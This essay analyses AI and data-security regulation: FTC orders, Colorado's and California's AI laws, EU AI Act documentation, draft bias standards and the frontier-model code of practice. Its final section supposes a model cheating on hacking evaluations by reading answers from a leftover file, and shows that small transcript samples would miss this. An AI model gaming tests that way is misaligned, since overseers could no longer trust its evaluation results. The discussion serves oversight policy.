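Three years later, the FTC's standard terms ran into trouble in a case against LabMD, a small laboratory that tested for cancer. Against company policy, LabMD's billing manager had the file-sharing program LimeWire on her computer, and through it she accidentally exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security firm, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services by falsely claiming that the file was spreading. It eventually arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

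The FTC concluded that LabMD's security as a whole was unreasonable. It ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" programme and undergo outside assessments every two years, as Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides with LabMD in Challenge to FTC Data Security Enforcement* reports. The order was to last until at least 2036, although LabMD had already stopped operating.

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit traced the FTC's standard to the common law of negligence and assumed, without deciding, that LabMD had broken it, but still threw out the FTC's order. A company that violates an FTC order can owe up to $41,484 a day, or about $15 million a year, so the order has to state clearly what the company must do. In a passage quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), the court said this order told LabMD to overhaul its security "to meet an indeterminable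 standard of reasonableness". Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Reins in the Federal Trade Commission* describes the court's example of what would follow, in which LabMD improves its security, the FTC finds the result inadequate, and equally qualified experts disagree before a judge.

The two rulings are more consistent than they first appear. A statute that covers every business can use a broad standard, because courts will work out its meaning over time. An order that exposes one firm to daily penalties needs more precision, and records and named measures are much easier to specify precisely than security is. Whether a company trained its staff this year is a yes-or-no question, unlike whether its network is reasonably safe. A regulator that has to write enforceable orders will therefore tend to require things it can easily check.

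The FTC's next orders took that approach. In *New and improved FTC data security orders*, Smith (2020), then head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, listed the changes in seven orders from 2019 and acknowledged that the agency had the LabMD ruling in mind.

| Subject | Typical order, 2002 to 2018 | Orders of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Security programme | Written and "reasonably designed" | Written, with listed safeguards "at a minimum" |
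| Safeguards | Whatever the company's own risk assessment calls for | Also specific ones, such as staff training, access controls, software patching or encryption |
| Outside assessor | Reviews the programme every two years | Must also cite evidence, sample records, interview staff and keep working papers; the FTC approves the assessor |
| Management | A named employee in charge | Also a yearly presentation to the board and a yearly certificate from a senior officer |

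Smith expected the certificates to force senior managers to find out what their security staff were doing. He cited a study that found companies with an information-security chief or equivalent in top management were 35% less likely to have a breach. The study measured reported breaches, and those companies probably differ in other ways too, so it gives only weak support for the new requirement.

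Milch and Bieler noticed that the word "reasonable" had almost vanished from the orders' security terms, a change Smith didn't mention. They doubt that this helped. "At a minimum" implies that more may be necessary, and the only guide to how much more is the old standard, since the FTC still refers to reasonable security in its complaints and press releases. They are right that the full extent of the duty is unclear, but the orders did make the basic requirements clearer, because a company now knows several things it must do. The full extent may stay vague for a long time, since settling companies usually give up their right to appeal.

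The FTC's recent order against GoDaddy follows the same model. The agency alleged that the web host had failed to use multi-factor authentication or watch for threats. GoDaddy settled, and the order became final in May 2025, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC Fines GoDaddy for Weak Security Data Breaches* (2025). According to the law firm ZwillGen's summary of the proposed terms, GoDaddy must put its security programme in writing, give it to the board or a responsible senior officer, and document the risks it finds.

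### Colorado's bargain

In May 2024 Colorado tried to write into a statute what the FTC had worked out over two decades of settlements. Senate Bill 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. It required developers of these systems and the businesses that use them ("deployers") to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination means unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability.

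The law then listed the documents. A developer had to tell its customers about the system's intended uses, its known limits, the kinds of data it had trained on and how the developer had tested it for discrimination. Most deployers needed a risk-management policy and an impact assessment, which they had to repeat every year and after any substantial change, and keep for at least three years after they last used the system. An employer with a tool that ranks applicants would have had to write down:

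- what the tool was for,
- what risks of discrimination it posed and what the employer had done about them,
- what data went in and what came out,
- how the employer measured its performance, and
- how it monitored the tool in use.

Only the state's Attorney General could enforce the law. If he sued a company that had done what the law listed, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care unless he showed otherwise. The EU's presumption of conformity gives a similar benefit to those who follow official technical standards.

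Colorado took some of the list's content from existing frameworks. The risk-management programme had to be reasonable in light of a recognised framework, and the first one the law named was the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. A company that followed such a framework, and that found and fixed a violation itself, had a separate defence.

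NIST wrote its framework as voluntary advice. It sorts the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and divides these into several dozen outcomes. One outcome under "measure" is that an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. The framework sets no limit on bias, so a vendor whose tool recommends men twice as often as women could meet that outcome as well as one whose tool treats them equally, as long as both measured the bias and recorded the result. NIST deliberately let each organisation decide how much risk to accept because it was writing for every industry, which makes sense for voluntary advice. But when the framework is used as evidence of reasonable care, a record of having considered costs and risks replaces Hand's comparison of them.

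Colorado's law referred to the latest version of NIST's framework, which also gave a federal agency some control over state law. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That revision could have weakened the part of the framework most relevant to a law against discrimination. Texas took a similar risk. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to some companies that discover their own violations and substantially follow NIST's companion guide for generative AI.

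### Paper compliance or no notice

Critics of such presumptions worry that companies will complete the documents without taking care. LabMD shows how that can happen without any bad faith. It had a compliance programme, staff training, firewalls and a rule against installing programs like LimeWire, yet LimeWire was on the billing manager's computer. In its privacy policy, Wyndham promised customers firewalls and encryption that, according to the FTC, it didn't use. An impact assessment is even easier to produce, since a consultant can reuse one for a hundred clients with small changes. A court that presumes care from a complete set of documents would give each of those clients the same credit as a company that redesigned its product.

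The reply is that a bare duty of care tells small firms almost nothing. They would have to learn what it requires from lawsuits, mostly against other firms. In the Wyndham case, the judges asked how a company in 2008 would have known to look for guidance in FTC complaints. The agency's lawyer could say only that "if you're a careful general counsel" you pay attention to what the FTC does. A start-up with nine employees has no general counsel, but it can work through a list of documents, and a presumption of reasonable care gives it a reason to spend money on preparing them.

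Both sides are partly right, and their disagreement depends on what it takes to rebut the presumption. A copied assessment won't protect a company for long if the Attorney General can rebut the presumption by showing that the company's practice didn't match its documents, but it will protect the company very well if he has to prove that the documents themselves were defective. Colorado's law didn't say which standard applied, and no court ever had to decide.

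California's legislators drafted a stricter version the same year. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety, but in August 2024 the legislators replaced this with reasonable care, a standard courts already had experience applying.

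The bill still required a written safety and security protocol, which the developer had to keep for as long as the model was available and five years more, and an annual outside audit from 2026. But meeting these requirements created no presumption of reasonable care. The bill listed four relevant but not conclusive considerations: how good the protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and documented the risks. The second was aimed at developers that wrote a protocol but did not follow it. The third would have put the rule of *The T.J. Hooper* into statute, since matching competitors' protocols would have counted in a developer's favour without settling the matter.

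This seems the better design, at least for large companies that can bear the uncertainty. It would have suited Colorado's small employers less well, because four considerations that settle nothing give a firm without lawyers little more guidance than a bare duty does. The design was never tested, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and contains no general duty of care.

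### What was left in Colorado

Colorado's reasonable-care duty never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law with reservations, and businesses objected to the risk-management programmes and impact assessments it required.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs SB 24-205, which is to apply from 1 February 2026 |
| May 2025 | A bill to amend it fails |
| August 2025 | A special session postpones it to 30 June 2026 |
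| April 2026 | xAI sues, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocks enforcement |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs SB 26-189, which repeals and replaces it |
| 6 October 2026 | The Attorney General's department publishes interim draft rules |
| 26 October 2026 | Public hearing on the rules |
| 1 January 2027 | The new law takes effect, and the rules are due |

The bill that last rewrote the law went from introduction to signature in two weeks, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), though the Colorado House Democrats explained that a task force convened by the governor had spent months on the policy behind it. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, contrasts the old law's steps to prevent discrimination with the new law's focus on notice.

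The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the documentation duties but contains no duty of reasonable care, no presumption, no impact assessment and no mention of NIST. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended and known harmful uses, the categories of data they trained it on, its known limits and how to monitor it. A deployer that uses the system in turning someone down must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days, and must offer a human review of the decision if that is "commercially reasonable".

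Both must keep, for at least three years, the records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". For developers these include version numbers, change logs and notices of updates. The duty of reasonable care is gone, but the word "reasonable" now governs how much they must document. This is a smaller question than how carefully to build a hiring tool, but it is uncertain in the same way. A vendor that updates its software weekly has to decide whether to describe each of the 156 updates over three years in full or in one line.

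The records no longer give any legal protection. The law provides that complying with it is no defence to a claim under any other law, and it expressly leaves developers and deployers open to suits under the state's existing discrimination statutes, in which courts will divide liability according to fault. A vendor also cannot use its contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the customer. An employer with complete records and a biased tool is therefore still liable, which answers the worry about paper compliance. The change also removes the incentive to record anything beyond the minimum. A vendor that tested its tool for bias and recorded an awkward result was partway to a presumption of care under the old law, but the same record may now be used as evidence against it.

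The Attorney General must again fill in the details, writing rules on what rejected applicants should be told and how human review should work. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would arrive just before companies had to follow them. The department had offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations" but had not defined them, which he said gave businesses nothing concrete to plan against. He asked for a grace period of at least twelve months or, failing that, for the rules to include the department's offer. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

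Companies have less to fear than this suggests. Until 2030, the Attorney General generally has to give them 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks they can fix it and they didn't break the law knowingly or repeatedly. He may also find few violations, since the legislature gave his department $46,190 to carry out the law in its first budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

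## Technical standards: documentation for high-risk AI in the EU

The hiring and lending software that Colorado tried to regulate through "reasonable care" is high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires technical documentation for each high-risk system and lists what it must contain. Its requirements for the quality of the system are vaguer, such as "sufficiently representative" data and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Two private European standards bodies are responsible for deciding what these phrases mean in practice. They are more than a year late, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules for hiring and lending software to December 2027.

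### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product route covers AI used as a safety component in goods that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as lifts. The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and the courts. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples.

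Providers have some say in both. If a system is on the list but performs only a narrow clerical task, its provider may conclude that it poses no significant risk, as long as it documents that assessment. On the product side, the European Union's 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component to functions that the provider intends to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. This would include software that stops a lift's doors from closing on someone, but not software that shortens waiting times. How a provider describes its system's purpose therefore helps decide whether it needs the file.

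### What goes in the file

Under Article 11, the provider must write the documentation before it puts the system on the market and keep it up to date. The file has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, clearly enough for officials to check. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, and the table shows the main ones.

| Part of the file | What Annex IV requires | What the provider still has to decide |
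|---|---|---|
| General description | Intended purpose, version, hardware, instructions for use | How narrowly to state the purpose |
| Development | Design choices and assumptions, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data | How much detail to give |
| Testing | Metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, with dated and signed reports | Which metrics to use, and what result is good enough |
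| Performance | Capabilities and limits, including accuracy for specific groups | Which groups to examine |
| Choice of metrics | Why the performance metrics are appropriate | What "appropriate" means |
| Standards | The harmonised standards applied, or a detailed description of the solutions used instead | Whether to follow the standards |

The annex also requires providers to describe how they manage risks, what they changed over the system's life and how they will monitor the system in use. Like the SEC's Regulation S-K, it sets the topics but largely leaves the level of detail to the writer. Small firms may provide the same elements in simplified form, and the 2026 amendments also lighten the documentation duties of somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

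Providers must use the technical documentation to show that a system meets the Act's requirements, and those requirements contain the terms that are hardest to interpret. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose, but it doesn't give a method for measuring this or set a threshold for sufficiency.

### From "sufficiently representative" to a record

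Suppose a provider sells a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs in the Netherlands. The provider has 40,000 old CVs and sets aside 4,000 to test the tool. These figures are invented.

The provider must first define the population that the data should represent. The intended purpose suggests the people who will apply for these jobs, but no complete record of them exists. The provider could instead use past applicants, current warehouse workers or everyone of working age. Past applicants seem closest, but if older people have stopped applying to companies that never hired them, their share of past applications will be too low.

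It must then choose which characteristics to compare. Ten characteristics with only two values each would divide the applicants into 1,024 groups of about 39 CVs each, so nobody can check every combination. Some characteristics, such as ethnic origin, aren't in the CVs, and data protection law tightly restricts collecting them. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, under strict safeguards.

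The provider can then measure the gap. For age, it might look like this:

| Age | Share of past applicants | Share of the CVs | Second share divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 40% | 55% | 1.38 |
| 35 to 54 | 42% | 39% | 0.93 |
| 55 and over | 18% | 6% | 0.33 |

A technical standard could set a threshold for that ratio, such as 0.8. The oldest group would fail, because it would need at least 14.4% of the CVs. Alternatively, the standard could require the provider to have enough CVs to measure how well the tool works for each group. The test data contain 240 CVs from applicants aged 55 and over. If a quarter of them are qualified and the tool finds 80% of those 60 people, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or 10 percentage points. For applicants under 35, with 550 qualified people in the test data, it is about 3 points.

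To reduce the margin of error for the oldest group to 5 points, the provider needs about 246 qualified people from that group, or 984 CVs. The two thresholds can give opposite results. If 14.4% of the 4,000 test CVs came from older applicants, the data would pass the ratio test, but the margin of error would still be about 6.5 points. A test set of 100,000 CVs with only 1,000 from older applicants would be precise enough but fail the ratio test badly. A small share of older applicants matters most in training, because the tool then learns mainly from younger people's careers, while a small number matters most in testing.

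If the data fall short, the provider can collect more CVs, give the existing ones more weight in training, or narrow the intended purpose. It could also argue that the gap does no harm, since the law only requires data to be "sufficiently" representative. In each case, the standard could require a record of the population and its source, the groups compared, the gap, the threshold and the date it was set, and the provider's response. An inspector could then recalculate the figures. Without a standard, a provider could simply repeat the law by writing that its data "are sufficiently representative of the intended population".

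The draft European standard on datasets, prEN 18284, defines metrics and a method for assessing representativeness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The standard is meant for any kind of data and any AI technology, so a universal threshold is unlikely to work. A level that suits CVs may make no sense for X-ray images. A general standard can more easily specify the steps of an assessment than a threshold, and providers will probably have to justify their thresholds themselves.

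### Choosing a measure of fairness

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, already works this way. The standards bodies opened it for public comment in October 2026. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) explains why the standard's drafters could not simply define fairness, using an example of two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in the first and 20 in the second. If a tool finds 80% of the qualified people in each group and wrongly recommends 10% of the others, it recommends 45 people from the first group, 40 of them qualified, and 24 from the second, 16 of them qualified.

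| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants recommended | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants recommended | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Total recommended | 45 | 24 |
| Chance that a recommended applicant is qualified | 89% | 67% |

The tool finds qualified people and makes wrong recommendations at the same rates in both groups. But it recommends almost twice as many people from group A, and its recommendations for group B are less reliable. No tool can equalise all four measures when the groups differ like this, so somebody has to decide which matters most.

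The draft leaves that decision to the provider but regulates how the provider makes it. The provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, age and disability. For each risk, it must choose a metric, justify the choice, and set the error it will tolerate before running any tests. It records the results in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

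The draft also treats a system as unacceptable until tests show otherwise. If the warehouse tool's provider tolerates a difference of 5 points between age groups but can measure the older group only to within 10 points, it can't show that the tool is acceptable and has to collect more CVs. If the draft instead presumed that systems were acceptable, the same limited data would help the provider, because nobody could prove that the difference was too large.

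The NIST framework behind Colorado's old law also recommended measuring bias but set no limit on it. The European draft is stricter because the provider must commit to a limit before it sees the results, but the provider still chooses that limit. As Napolitano also notes, the draft requires testing of the data and the tool's output but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. A provider could therefore complete a bias profile without finding out whether its customers hire fewer older people.

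### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985 the EU has often limited its product laws to essential requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. For the AI Act, the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national institutes such as DIN, to write the standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. The public can comment on each draft through the national institutes in a stage called the enquiry, and the members normally then vote. The Commission then reviews the text and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

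Under Article 40, a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A cybersecurity standard, for example, gives no presumption about data quality. Most providers of systems on the Annex III list assess their own compliance, so the presumption matters to them mainly if an authority later questions their compliance. Providers of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, can choose to assess themselves only if they have applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise they need an outside body. Annex IV requires companies that do not follow the standards to describe in detail what they did instead.

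In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They may object if a draft departs from the law but may not dictate its technical content. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. It also refused to accept the international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, partly because "risk" in that standard means risk to an organisation's objectives, while in the Act it means harm to people.

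For the final review, the Commission will use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Its criteria include that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. The draft standard on bias can meet the second criterion, since anyone with the data could repeat a test against a fixed tolerance. It is less likely to meet the first, because two providers of similar hiring tools could choose different metrics and tolerances, justify their choices well, and both be presumed to conform, even though one tool rejects far more older applicants.

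Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if, for example, the standards miss their deadline or take too little account of fundamental rights. These specifications also carry a presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least as good. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications but might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

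### Late drafts and new dates

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. In June 2025 it moved the deadline to August, and the standards bodies missed that too, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first deadline was unrealistic because it allowed less than two years. European standards take six years on average, and a reform the Commission proposed in October 2026 aims to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also set firmer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can fall back on common specifications.

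CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the first of the requested standards, in July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Because it covers how a company organises its work, the warehouse provider can't use it to judge whether its CVs are representative. The table is based on a July 2026 list from Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité (*AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026), with later changes added.

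| Subject | Number | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Opened for public comment in October |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
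| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

None of the major standards on the list is about the technical file itself, so its contents will have to come from the records those standards require, such as the bias profile.

Most high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Systems on the Annex III list now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than planned, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year longer. Late standards were only part of the cause. Legislators also blamed slow preparation in the member states, which better drafting in JTC 21 would not have fixed.

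CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up in October 2025, when they decided that a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the formal vote and gave the most delayed drafts to smaller groups. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the first change "exceptional and temporary" and explains that when a draft skips the vote, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If a trade union finds a serious flaw in the bias standard during the enquiry, the flawed text might therefore be published, and perhaps cited, before anyone corrects it. The law firm CMS reports that some of the drafters thought the shortcut likely to do serious harm to standardisation. The smaller groups handled the drafts on datasets and bias, where the choices affect people's rights most directly.

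### Who should make these choices

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, two legal scholars, argued in 2021 that the real rule-making under the proposed Act would happen in the standards bodies. Few people outside the industry know these bodies or can take part in them. The bodies mostly have experience with technical matters such as the strength of a toy or the wiring of an appliance, but how many qualified older applicants a tool may overlook is a political question as well as a technical one.

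Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford set out three ways for the committees to handle such questions. The committees can answer the questions themselves and face doubts about their right to do so. They can write down only what everyone already agrees on, which leaves the difficult part to developers. The researchers favour the third option, disclosure, in which the committees require developers to test, document and publish, so that people with a better claim to decide have the facts.

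The draft standard on bias requires testing and documentation, but the bias profile goes to the authorities and not to the public. A rejected applicant can't learn which measure of fairness the provider chose or how large a disparity it accepted, and Napolitano regards this as one of the main gaps in the system. Her example is Facebook's delivery of job advertisements. In France, it showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Global Witness, a campaign group, discovered this by running its own test, and equality bodies in the Netherlands and France later ruled that the system discriminated. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that it only tries to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. A bias profile based on that aim could have shown no problem.

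The composition of JTC 21 is also in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks business lobbying, counted 143 members, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% universities and 9% civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire counts only those who answered it, and an independent expert may also be a consultant. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and the committee's rules forbid participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent.

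Civil society groups take part in the committee's work. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that consumer, union, small-business and children's rights groups were among about 200 participants at the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. Small Business Standards chairs the working group on risk and quality management. But such groups have little money for the work. On average, the EU gives the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, and these sums cover their work on all standards, not only those for AI.

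The case for leaving the work to these committees rests on expertise. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into tests takes people who have built such systems, and that companies will be the main users of the result. If it applied the conflict-of-interest rules of its own expert groups, AI providers could not take part. Expertise is a strong reason to let the committees decide how to measure representativeness, because the warehouse example needed a statistician and few legislators would have noticed that the two thresholds can give different results. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide how large a gap in error rates applicants should have to accept, because a provider has no special knowledge of that and saves money if a larger gap is allowed. Speed is also a weaker argument than it was, since the committee was quicker than the European average and still took more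 than three years to finish one standard.

### Private texts with public effects

Two judgments of the Court of Justice determine how far the law treats these texts as public. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned a Dublin youth centre whose floors and ceilings cracked because of a mineral in the crushed stone beneath it. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone, which a private body had written. The Court held that it could, because the standard formed part of EU law, and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how standards bodies prepare such texts. If a national court has to decide what the bias standard means by a justified metric, it can therefore refer the question to the Court of Justice.

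In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court held that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. Price is also an obstacle to access. The British standards institute sells a 2024 JTC 21 report on data quality, which isn't a harmonised standard, for £322, according to BSI's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*.

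The Commission reads the second ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling now covers EN 18286 but not the drafts, the minutes or the list of participants. It adds that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Court had dealt only with finished standards. She noted that the Court had left open whether the public interest extends to minutes and participants' names.

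The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to her office's case page for the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) that she had still asked the Commission for more openness. The standards on datasets and bias are unfinished, so greater openness could still let outsiders see who argued for which tolerance before the Commission cites the finished standards.

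## Safety frameworks and model reports for the most advanced AI

Instead of waiting for the standards bodies, the European Commission relied on a group of independent experts, who finished the safety rules for the most advanced models in nine months. The rules are one chapter of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. A company that follows this chapter writes a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from all its models, and a model report, which covers the tests, risks and safeguards of a single model. California and New York require the largest developers to have safety frameworks but let them decide most of the contents.

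### Three laws

Article 55 of the AI Act sets broadly worded duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks, ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, expands these four duties into ten commitments and 32 measures. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only this chapter.

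California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework on ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, outside testing, the protection of model weights and the risks of internal use. The framework covers "catastrophic" risks, which the statute defines partly in numbers. A model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime autonomously, or evading control.

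New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first passed, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in March 2026 replaced most of the text with wording close to California's.

| | EU: Article 55 and the code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP; the main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | The same size and revenue limits |
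| Broad words | "State of the art", "adequate", "without undue delay" | "Foreseeable and material risk", "summaries" | Much the same as California's |
| Who specifies them | The code's drafters, the AI Office and, in time, standards bodies | Mostly the developer | The developer, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules |
| Main reader | The AI Office | The public | The public |
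| What the company may redact | From the AI Office's copy, only what national security law requires | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar grounds |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million in fines in the EU. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of that developer's revenue.

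The EU and California compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter wrote it assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the limit or add tests based on what a model can do. California's revenue limit avoids some of this problem, but a start-up there with a very capable model and few customers need only report incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and languages.

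In California, large developers write most of the detailed rules themselves. SB 53 requires them to comply with their own published frameworks, so a company that promises to hire outside testers for every model can owe a penalty if it skips them once. Promising only to "consider" outside testers carries much less risk, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Listed companies have a similar reason because investors can sue over half-truths. New York's amended text discourages vagueness slightly by requiring developers to describe in detail how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe how they approach it.

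The three laws overlap enough in subject that one document can serve them all. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, drafted a sample for an imaginary developer. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws first on the EU chapter and then on SB 53, probably because the EU's text is much more specific and a developer that satisfies it has little to add for California.

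### The form that leaves out safety tests

The code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which providers can use for both the technical file and the document for downstream businesses. The form turns the minimum contents listed in the Act's annexes into fields and marks which readers should receive each answer. Some fields require precise answers, such as the number of parameters to at least two significant figures.

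The documentation form in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* doesn't cover severe risks. Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter covers the extra documentation for models with systemic risk, but it lists subjects rather than fields to fill in. A provider can therefore complete the form without mentioning whether its model can break into a computer network.

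### One cyberattack test under three laws

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for all three laws to apply. It gives the model 50 hacking tasks in a simulated network, with ten attempts at each. The version meant for release solves 34 tasks at least once. A test version that the company never trained to refuse harmful requests solves 43.

Under the EU code, the company must first write a framework that sorts cyberattack risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond the current model. It must also estimate when it expects to reach the next tier. If the framework sets a tier at 40 tasks, the release version falls short at 34 and the unrestricted version passes at 43. The code requires the company to compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have pushed it as hard as they can. It also requires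 a safety margin, because testers may have missed abilities and users may get round the safeguards. So the company can't just report the 34. It must also explain why people won't get at the abilities behind the 43. But the company chooses the 40-task threshold itself, much as the provider of a hiring tool chooses its own tolerance under the draft standard on bias.

The model report must then contain both scores, the tasks, the scoring method, how testers drew out the model's best performance, and a comparison with human hackers if the company has one. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These let officials see what the model did, but five samples can easily miss a problem. Ten attempts at each of 50 tasks would produce 500 records. If the model cheated in ten of them, for instance by finding the answers in a file that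 testers had left behind, five random records would have about a 10% chance of including a cheating attempt. Officials would need about 130 records for a 95% chance of seeing one. The code lets the AI Office ask for more samples, so officials who suspect a problem can get them. It also requires the company to include any record that matters for understanding a risk, but the company has to notice that record first.

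The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it puts the model on the market. It may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company immediately sends an interim version that justifies the release. Signatories publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

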